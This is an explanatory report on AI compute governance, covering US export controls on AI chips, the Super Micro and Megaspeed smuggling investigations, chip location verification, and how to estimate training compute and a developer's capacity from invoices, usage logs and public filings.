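Finally, an independent auditor checks that the seller did all this. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring a report for any customer that buys more than a set number of chips within 12 months. A yearly total can reveal a large purchase made through many small orders. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes a Singapore case in which prosecutors say two companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions over about nine months. That averages 22 servers per transaction, which might not attract much attention. The two companies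 also shared a senior officer, so a search of directors and executives could have linked them.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both the customer checks and the audits "medium". The checks work best before a sale and can't show where chips go afterwards. The audits depend partly on sellers admitting which customers have crossed the threshold.

### What a seller cannot choose to ignore

Under BIS's customer guidance, a seller must inquire when there are warning signs, which BIS calls "red flags". The seller also can't "self-blind", meaning deliberately avoid information that would reveal a problem. For example, it can't tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

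According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA and the server makers aren't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. Without the ban on self-blinding, a manufacturer would therefore be safest knowing as little as possible about its resellers' customers. The reseller remains liable for its own violations even if it is a foreign company, although American investigators may need another government's help to see its records.

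### The affiliates rule, and whether it applies now

The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the organisations it names, so a listed company's subsidiary with a different name could buy without the parent's restrictions. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, or 50% Rule, to end this. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain sanctions lists.

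The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so a company owned 30 per cent by one and 20 per cent by another falls under the rule. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If Quillon were on the Entity List, its 60 per cent stake in Tarn would bring Tarn under the rule, and Tarn's 55 per cent stake in Larch would then bring in Larch, even though Quillon's economic share of Larch is only 33 per cent.

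The rule depends on ownership, not control. A listed company that appoints every director of a buyer but owns only 40 per cent of the shares would not trigger it, although the seller might still have reason to investigate. American companies are exempt whoever owns them.

When several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the subsidiary, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Under Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a listed organisation owns part of the buyer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) describes the standard as strict liability, under which not knowing about the owner may reduce a penalty but doesn't excuse the violation.

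The rule is not in force as of late November 2026. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't changed the rule's text, so the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

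Lawyers seem to disagree about what applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. Dechert say the suspension covers the licensing requirements "and related provisions", which could include a red flag introduced with the rule. A cautious seller will trace ownership anyway, since the buyer's ultimate parent matters separately under the Remote Access Rule.

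### The Super Micro indictment

In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, of conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. The machines allegedly did not match their labels. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared the non-working replicas described earlier for an inspection, and that one defendant attended it under a false identity. An indictment is not a finding of guilt.

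An inspector comparing serial-number stickers with an inventory could have found a perfect match. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives against those submitted in advance, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment works. They don't report how many servers were involved or who uncovered the alleged scheme, so the case is better evidence of what an inspection needs to include than of how quickly anyone notices a diversion.

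### Megaspeed, where the records disagreed

Many more records exist on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds data centres and rents out their capacity. According to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, it began in 2015 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. Trade records show that it has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from NVIDIA. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that NVIDIA approved Megaspeed within four days and that Megaspeed became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

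The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. An Arabic summary of a New York Times report, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, describes a BIS official's visit to a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia that September. Some NVIDIA equipment was still in its boxes, and officials worried that it might be moved elsewhere after the visit, but they had no conclusive evidence. Servers can also still be in boxes because a data centre is waiting for power.

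In May 2025, eight months after that visit, Commerce asked NVIDIA for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS officials inspected the company with Singaporean police.

The most important disagreement was over how many chips Megaspeed had. NVIDIA told the US government that its own inspections had found the hardware where it should be. But Bloomberg's analysis of trade records suggested that NVIDIA's calculations had left out about 50,000 units that Megaspeed bought through NVIDIA's hardware partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. NVIDIA later said it had inspected further warehouses containing the missing hardware, without saying how many chips it found there. The gap doesn't prove that any chips went to China, but it does show that an inspection can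 find every chip on its list and still miss others because the list is incomplete.

Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after NVIDIA stopped selling to it. The chips might have come from earlier sales or through a server maker, but an overseer would want to see the invoices.

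The ownership records don't show who benefits from the chips either. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports NVIDIA's December 2025 statement that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that an internal review had found no diversion. It also cites a Financial Times report that subsidiaries of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 and that Alibaba was its largest customer. Both accounts can be true, because a shareholder register doesn't list lenders or users.

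Company registers are more helpful for finding companies that may be related. The Standard's *Megaspeed* (2026) found that MSFusion shared a director with Megaspeed, and shared a company secretary and registered address with two of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed. If that is right, the Affiliates Rule would not link the two companies even if it were in force, so BIS would have to restrict MSFusion by name.

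BIS added Megaspeed, MSFusion and five other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The listing came 26 months after the reported visit to Malaysia and 17 months after NVIDIA's own ban. Missing records explain only part of the delay. Business Today cites a report that BIS staff were told to clear requests involving NVIDIA with a senior official, and that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work in late 2025.

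### What investigators have and haven't found

BIS's listing is a judgement about risk and doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips. US authorities have not disclosed any charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware abroad, but its prime minister has said there is no evidence that any left the country.

Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 to find out whether servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence of such an offence by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that they gave her a stern warning after assessing that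 she had provided inaccurate information to downplay her role at the company. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, although Megaspeed has said it ended without adverse action.

The police couldn't test the declarations with Singaporean records alone. The ministry says the police repeatedly asked the US authorities for help getting information from Super Micro, which had supplied servers, and received little. When a wider Singapore inquiry into server sales became public in 2025, a minister said that "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (CNA, *Probe on Nvidia exports*). That inquiry had begun with an anonymous tip-off, which suggests that the paperwork alone hadn't alerted anyone.

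The clearest physical trace so far came from a Chinese company's bank loan filings. In November 2026, Bloomberg found a serial number in them and entered it in a public warranty database, which showed that it belonged to a GB300 rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. According to the filings, the rack was in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed, though Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent it there. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports. A second company's filings mentioned 32 H200 servers but gave no serial numbers, so nobody could trace them this way. With a chip registry, officials could have looked up the rack's last registered owner without Gigabyte's help.

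### Checking the chips themselves

These cases suggest that paper checks are good at finding suspicious buyers and inconsistent totals but poor at locating the hardware, which requires someone to check the chips themselves.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "high" in effectiveness, but call them costly, labour-intensive and invasive. The inspector needs an independent list of what the buyer received, including sales through server makers and resellers. Even a rough total helps. If all of Megaspeed's 17,544 GB300s came in standard racks of 72, they would fill about 244 racks weighing more than 365 tonnes. An inspector who found a building with room for only 50 racks would know that something was wrong without checking serial numbers.

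Inspectors also need to look beyond the buildings a company tells them about. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose reliance on visits to particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors looking for chips could use trade data and power records to help decide which other sites to visit.

Video inspections cost less than physical visits because nobody has to travel. Staff at the data centre carry a camera while an auditor tells them which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald rate these inspections only "medium" and prefer physical visits for high-risk sites.

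The cheapest continuous check of a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies using its built-in cryptographic key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip should be no more than 200 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A reply from Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be slow.

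Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure would be $12.50 per chip per year, compared with a purchase price of about $45,000 for each of Megaspeed's GB300s. NVIDIA is developing a version of the technology, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

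A capable adversary could distort the timings, so the method works best with many landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be. It also can't locate a chip until someone installs and connects it, so it would not have found the boxed equipment in Malaysia. A sensible arrangement would check the location of every installed chip and send inspectors when a chip has not responded for too long or responds from the wrong place.

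Location checks and inspections cannot replace the ownership search, because they can show that a chip is in Malaysia but not whether a local bank or a Chinese developer is renting it.

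## How to turn records into an estimate of computing power

Once an overseer knows who a customer is, it can next estimate how much computing the customer's chips could have done. The estimate is the product of four numbers. Finding them is harder than multiplying them, because only some come from reliable records and the others are close to guesses.

### Four numbers and the records behind them

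The audits of cloud companies that Avellar and Grunewald propose use the same formula as the first section:

total FLOP = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

| Term | Best record | Fallback | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Allocation log or serial-number inventory | Invoice or reservation | Counting chips that nobody has installed yet |
| Peak FLOP/s | Chip model on the bill, looked up in the maker's specification | TPP figure in a report to BIS | Using the rate for the wrong number length |
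| Active seconds | Metered usage report | Start and end dates of the reservation | Counting idle time as work |
| Utilization | Counters on the chips | Power draw, or an assumed figure | Assuming a figure that doesn't fit the job |

Active seconds are easier to establish for customers who rent machines on demand than for those who reserve them. Heim and colleagues note that providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or the hour, but for reserved machines by the day or the month. A reservation therefore shows only how long the customer could have used the chips, so an estimate based on it is an upper limit on the computation done.

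Utilization is the weakest of the four. The best evidence for it comes from the chips themselves. According to Ansari, H100s already have counters that track operations, memory accesses and power use, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and they have little protection against tampering. Even without tampering, the count can be too high for an overseer's purpose because it may include operations unrelated to the job in question.

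Without measurements, an overseer has to assume a figure. The examples here use 40 per cent. Heim and colleagues use 34 per cent in one of their examples, and using that figure here would lower every result below by 15 per cent.

### A cluster of 10,000 H100s

Suppose the invented developer Fjord Models rents 10,000 H100s from Nordhall, the invented Norwegian data centre company, and runs them for 90 days. Each chip has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds:

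10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about three times the level at which a developer has to notify the European Commission.

A chip's peak rate can be calculated from TPP, the unit BIS uses. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which is about 16,000 TPP per chip. Dividing by 16, for 16-bit numbers, gives a peak rate of about 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second.

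Because the H200 has the same peak rate as the H100 in this estimate, 10,000 H200s would also give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Fjord's chips were a newer model with a listed rate of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 10,000 of them would give 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 4,000 would match the H100 cluster. A record that gives the number of accelerators but not the model is therefore hard to use.

The estimate also depends on the length of the numbers the developer chose for training, which invoices don't show. Many accelerators work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a training run that uses 8-bit numbers can perform up to twice as many operations in the same time. The TPP of these accelerators is the same for both lengths because TPP multiplies speed by bit length.

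An estimate should list its inputs, because small differences between them are easy to miss. Heim and colleagues, for example, write that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations at 34 per cent utilization. If each chip had a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. Their figure is consistent with a peak rate of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, but they don't state the rate they used.

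### What 10^26 operations would cost

The same formula can also convert a legal threshold into the GPU-hours that would appear on a bill. At 40 per cent utilization, one H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million H100-hours, or roughly 32,000 H100s running for 90 days.

The hourly price of renting an H100 depends heavily on the type of contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals at specialised GPU clouds in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for 36 advertised offers, but warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. For one-year contracts, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports a rise from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in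 October 2026, lists $5.97 for the blocks of servers that AWS customers book and pay for in advance.

| Type of price | Per H100-hour | Bill for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million |
| Advertised offers, October 2026 | $3.53 | $245 million |
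| AWS prepaid blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $415 million |

An overseer converting a FLOP threshold into a spending threshold should start from the lowest plausible price. At $1.70 an hour, a $120 million contract is enough for 10^26 operations. An overseer who used the advertised median price and looked only at contracts above $245 million would miss that customer. Even $120 million might be too high a threshold, since a very large customer may negotiate a lower price and a newer chip may do more work per dollar.

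### What the 12 million TPP limit amounts to

The threshold in BIS's Remote Access Rule measures capacity, so comparing it with a training threshold requires multiplying it by a length of time. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the combined peak rate of the 750 to 760 H100s mentioned earlier.

At 40 per cent utilization, these chips together perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would take 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and between ten and eleven years to reach 10^26. A Chinese customer just under BIS's limit could therefore train a model large enough to trigger the EU's notification duty in about 13 months, but a 10^26 run would take too long to be useful. Renting the chips for a year at $2.74 per chip-hour would cost about $18 million.

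### When the invoice total is all there is

An overseer often has much less information than chip counts and hours. A bank or an auditor might see only a payment for "computing services". At $2.74 an hour, Fjord's 21.6 million H100-hours cost about $59.2 million. Suppose an official knows that amount and the dates, but nothing about the hardware.

The official has to guess the price per hour, the share of the bill that went to accelerators rather than storage and networking, the share of the paid time that the chips were running, and their utilization during that time. The table below uses the prices reported above, and its percentages are assumptions for illustration.

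| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per H100-hour | $5.97 | $2.74 | $1.70 |
| Share of the bill for accelerators | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of paid hours with a job running | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Utilization while running | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Active H100-hours | 5.6 million | 17.5 million | 34.8 million |
| Total FLOP | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

The high estimate is more than ten times the low one, and the official can't tell whether the customer has passed the 10^25 threshold. With the usage report, the official would know the 21.6 million hours and could see whether the chips had been idle. If they ran throughout, only utilization would be uncertain, and a range of 30 to 50 per cent gives 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^25, which is clearly above the threshold.

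The four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the truth is probably closer to the centre than to either end. An estimate can mistakenly count idle time twice, because some providers report utilization as an average over all paid hours, which already includes the hours when nothing was running.

The price is the largest source of error, and knowing the invoice date isn't enough to correct it. A customer who signed a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 was still paying that in September 2026, when a new customer would have paid far more. Discounts cause similar errors. If Fjord's contract gave it 30 per cent off $2.74, the same payment would cover nearly 31 million hours instead of 21.6 million.

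Spending is harder to convert into computing power when customers rent different kinds of chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a finding by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that rental prices had risen since January 2026 by 35 per cent for the H100, 160 per cent for the H200 and 120 per cent for the newer B200. An official who divided a recent H200 bill by January's price would overestimate the hours rented by a factor of 2.6. The H200 and H100 have about the same peak computing speed, but their prices rose by different amounts, so two customers with the same capacity could also have very different bills.

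An estimate of computing power from an invoice should include low, middle and high figures, with the assumptions behind each. Which figure matters depends on the question. An official deciding whether to ask a customer for its usage reports can reasonably look at the high figure. To claim that the customer has broken a limit, the official would need the low figure to exceed that limit.

### Checking one record against another

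Overseers can catch many errors by comparing records that ought to agree, especially when the records come from independent sources. If a provider's billing system copies its hours from the allocation log, a mistake in the log will appear in both records, and comparing them will not reveal it. An electricity meter or an export filing is a better check because neither depends on the provider's software.

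The simplest comparison is between billed hours and allocated hours. If the allocation log shows that a customer had 10,000 chips for 90 days, the bill should show 21.6 million chip-hours, apart from any that the provider refunded or gave away.

Power use is a rough check on whether the chips were running. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of at least 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, excluding cooling, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Fjord's 10,000 chips should therefore draw about 12.5 megawatts and use about 300,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an earlier language model. A run that small would be difficult to notice in a large data centre's electricity bill.

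Power is better evidence of how many chips were running than of how much they computed. Heim and colleagues note that a server draws considerably more power when running a job than when idle, but that power doesn't rise in proportion to the work. They suggest calibrating the estimate for each type of chip. A power reading also doesn't identify the job. Climate simulations and financial models can also draw a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often a search for AI training based on power alone would flag other work by mistake.

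Deliveries and inventory should agree as well, once the auditor subtracts the chips that have left. Suppose Nordhall has received 10,400 H100s since it opened, returned 100 to the seller and scrapped 50. Its inventory should list 10,250. If it lists 10,000, somebody has to explain the other 250, which is about a third of the number that would reach BIS's threshold. They could be in boxes, in a repair shop or in another country. The auditor should also use the same date for both records, because servers that arrive on 30 June and enter the inventory on 3 July will look missing at the end of June.

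### A gap of 3.2 million hours

Suppose the allocation log shows that Fjord had 21.6 million chip-hours, but Nordhall billed it for only 18.4 million. An overseer who used the bill would estimate Fjord's computing work at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^25.

The auditor first looks at when the gap arose. The daily records show that Nordhall billed for all 10,000 chips from day 31 onwards, but for only 5,560 during the first 30 days. The other 4,440 chips, over 30 days, account for the missing 3.2 million hours.

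The two obvious explanations are that Nordhall didn't charge for those chips and they were idle, or that it didn't charge for them even though they were running. The bill would be the better record of the work done in the first case and too low in the second.

The power readings can help tell these apart. Suppose the auditor has measured an idle server's power draw at 30 per cent of a busy one's. The servers would have drawn about 8.6 megawatts with 5,560 chips busy and 4,440 idle, and 12.5 megawatts with all 10,000 busy. The meter shows an average of 12.3 megawatts for those 30 days, so nearly all the chips must have been busy.

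The machines might have been running Nordhall's own tests, though, so the auditor asks for the job records, which link each job to an account. These show that the jobs were Fjord's. Nordhall explains that the machines were new and that it let Fjord use them for free until it was satisfied that they worked. The auditor adds the hours back, which raises the estimate by 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and notes that the billing system doesn't record free use. This gap in the billing records may matter more than the hours, because Nordhall could have given other customers free time too.

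If the job records had shown only Nordhall's tests, the auditor would have kept the lower figure. If Nordhall had been unable to produce any job records, the auditor should have reported a range from 2.6 to 3.1 × 10^25.

### Training, serving users, or both

Even an accurate total doesn't show what the customer did with the chips. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer could, for example, use the same group of machines for one large training run, several small ones, or running a finished model. All three could involve the same number of operations. The total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single training run. Fjord can't have used more than about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP on one model during these 90 days, and it may have used much less.

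Usage patterns can narrow this down. Suppose the logs show that 8,000 of Fjord's chips worked together at a steady rate for 60 days, while the other 2,000 were busy in the daytime and quiet at night. The 8,000 appear to have been used for a training run, which at 40 per cent utilization would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The 2,000 appear to have been serving users, who make fewer requests at night.

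Heim and colleagues list several signs of a large training run. The chips run at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. Providers already meter the data that goes into and out of a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so low internet traffic may be visible in the billing records. Traffic between the chips is usually visible only to the provider.

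Some work fits neither pattern well. Developers often improve a trained model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The model produces many answers in the process, so part of this work probably resembles serving users. Researchers also test many small designs before a large run, and these experiments may start and stop irregularly.

Software that classifies jobs automatically has done well in research, reaching the 95 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier. But Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so the results may not hold in a commercial data centre. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. For now, it is sensible to do as Heim and colleagues propose and ask the customer what the capacity is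 for, compare the answer with the technical data, and follow up where the two don't match.

Customers can also change providers partway through a run. If Fjord trained one model for 30 days with each of three providers, each provider would record about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the true total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. Each provider would have seen 10,000 chips in use at once, which is unusual enough to justify asking where the model came from and where it was going next.

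*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds in a simulation that developers could spread large training runs over many small sites, though less efficiently, so small sites do not rule out a large run.

### Why the same total means more each year

Even an overseer who knew exactly how many operations went into a model wouldn't know how capable it was, because better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given capability. Barnett's 2026 estimates of this reduction, mentioned earlier, range from a factor of 3 to 60 per year.

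The table shows how much work and money it would take in later years to match Fjord's 90-day run, assuming Fjord used all of it to train one model and the rental price stayed at $2.74 an hour.

| | If the work falls by a factor of 3 each year | If it falls by a factor of 60 each year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, $59 million | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, $59 million |
| After one year | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, $1 million |
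| After two years | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, $6.6 million | 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, $16,000 |

The last figure assumes a sixtyfold improvement two years in a row, which few people would want to plan around. Even at the slower rate, though, the rental would cost less than $7 million after two years, well below any spending threshold based on today's frontier models.

This uncertainty is much larger than most of the errors in the records. Careful reconciliation might correct an estimate by 15 per cent, as it did for Fjord, while the two rates of improvement give results that differ by a factor of 20 after one year. More precise bills won't reduce that gap, so an overseer can learn more by comparing developers at the same point in time. A company with ten times the computing power of its competitors this year is probably attempting something they can't.

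That comparison is unreliable too if one company has better methods than the rest and keeps them secret. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, to get some of the benefit of a large training run without repeating it. The small model's computing total would not include the computing used to train the large one.

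## What public records show about a developer's growth

Outsiders can follow much of a large developer's growth even if they can't demand billing records or inspect buildings. Suppliers and lenders have to tell their investors about big contracts, and builders have to tell local authorities about generators. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example. Until October 2026, outsiders pieced together its computing deals from other companies' documents. Anthropic then had to describe the deals itself as it prepared to sell shares to the public, so readers can now check how much outsiders had missed.

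### What suppliers tell their investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A buyer's report gives its purchase commitments, the money it has promised to pay in later years. A cloud company reports the value of signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled, usually as one total for all customers. Sellers also disclose when a single customer accounts for a large share of revenue, often 10 per cent or more, though they may leave out the name. NVIDIA's latest annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing power from NVIDIA's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

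*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, published by the newsletter capefearadvisors in July 2026, collected what public filings revealed about Anthropic. The data centre company TeraWulf had reported a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. A company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic had about $35 billion of debt, and the details were spread across four other companies' filings. A deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings.

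Announcements of compute deals often give either the power capacity or the price, but not both. Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPU chips from 2027 without giving a price. *Meet the Father of Claude*, by the asset manager InterCapital, puts the total of the announced deals at about $145 billion, with at least $100 billion from Amazon and up to $45 billion from SpaceX. It could not include a figure for the Google and Broadcom deal, which turned out to be larger than the other two combined.

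### Anthropic's commitments, without counting them twice

Four totals for Anthropic's commitments circulated in 2026, and they measure different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $145 billion | InterCapital, before the filing | Announced deals with a published price |
| $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September | Six partners, from a confidential draft |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, after the filing of 26 October | Nine deals, including some with no fixed amount |
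| $900.9 billion | Observer, from the filing of 10 November | Purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion buildout was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the deals itself because the first public version of the filing left the total blank. Anthropic filled in the total about a week later, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) has the most recent figure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that the $900.9 billion excludes another $150–175 billion because that amount has no fixed dollar commitment.

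Adding these totals together would double-count spending, since they mostly describe the same contracts. Adding figures from the suppliers' documents would do the same. In October, banks and investment firms agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, a $63 billion deal described in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Broadcom guarantees up to about $43 billion of the lease. The purchase, the rent and the guarantee all concern the same equipment. Anthropic's Broadcom leases totaled $161.2 billion in the September draft and about $161 billion after the deal, so the $63 billion probably finances leases already in that total.

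Data centre rent can make estimates of a developer's chips too high. The seven deals with stated amounts that seem to be part of the $900.9 billion in commitments total about $644 billion, if each counts at its full value. The last of these deals ends in 2036, but the commitments run to 2045, so much of the other $257 billion may be rent for data centres, like the twenty-year lease in Kentucky. That rent may pay for the buildings that house the Broadcom chips, in which case counting it as money for more chips would count the same capacity twice.

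### From dollars to gigawatts

The filing gives no figures in gigawatts, so an outsider has to convert the money. Two prices are enough for a rough attempt.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, a gigawatt under cloud contracts cost roughly $13 billion a year. For leased equipment, Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networking for one gigawatt cost $26 billion. Both prices are per gigawatt of IT power, which excludes cooling.

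The table applies the cloud price to every deal except Broadcom's. It spreads each amount evenly over the contract, apart from SpaceXAI's, which is at the full monthly rate of $3.1 billion. The Nscale and Lambda contracts are assumed to last seven years.

| Partner | Amount | Average per year | Rough power | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in rent | $32 billion | 6.2 GW | Only on default |
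| Google | About $121 billion | $17 billion | 1.3 GW | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | 2.9 GW | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | 0.8 GW | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | 0.5 GW | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for undelivered parts |
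| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | $6 billion | 0.5 GW | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | $6 billion | 0.5 GW | Partly, if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time |

The Google amount comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, which had the updated filing. The other amounts and terms come from Tom's Hardware.

The rows add up to about 13 gigawatts. Rental prices have risen a lot since 2025, and if Anthropic pays twice as much per gigawatt as OpenAI did, the cloud deals would buy half as much capacity and the total would fall to about 9. It would fall further if Google houses the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, because some chips would then be counted in both rows. With the mix of chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, 9 to 13 gigawatts would be about 8 to 11 million H100-equivalents, and newer chips should give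 more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025 at about 16 million.

The investment analyst Peterson (2026) added up the same company's deals and got over 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Some of the difference must come from deals with no fixed price, including $125–150 billion of further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Another part probably arises because companies tend to announce the maximum. InterCapital lists the Amazon deal at up to 5 gigawatts, which would cost $65 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 price, but Anthropic has promised Amazon only about $11 billion a year. Amazon's chips are cheaper than NVIDIA's, but surely not six times cheaper, so the gigawatt figure must include capacity that Anthropic may eventually take but isn't yet obliged to pay for. An overseer should record both figures and not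 treat either as the size of the purchase.

### What is running now

Past spending is the best public indicator of capacity in use, because Anthropic records the expense as the capacity becomes available. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At $13 billion per gigawatt-year, that pays for an average of 1.4 gigawatts, perhaps a ninth or a sixth of what the table suggests it has signed up for.

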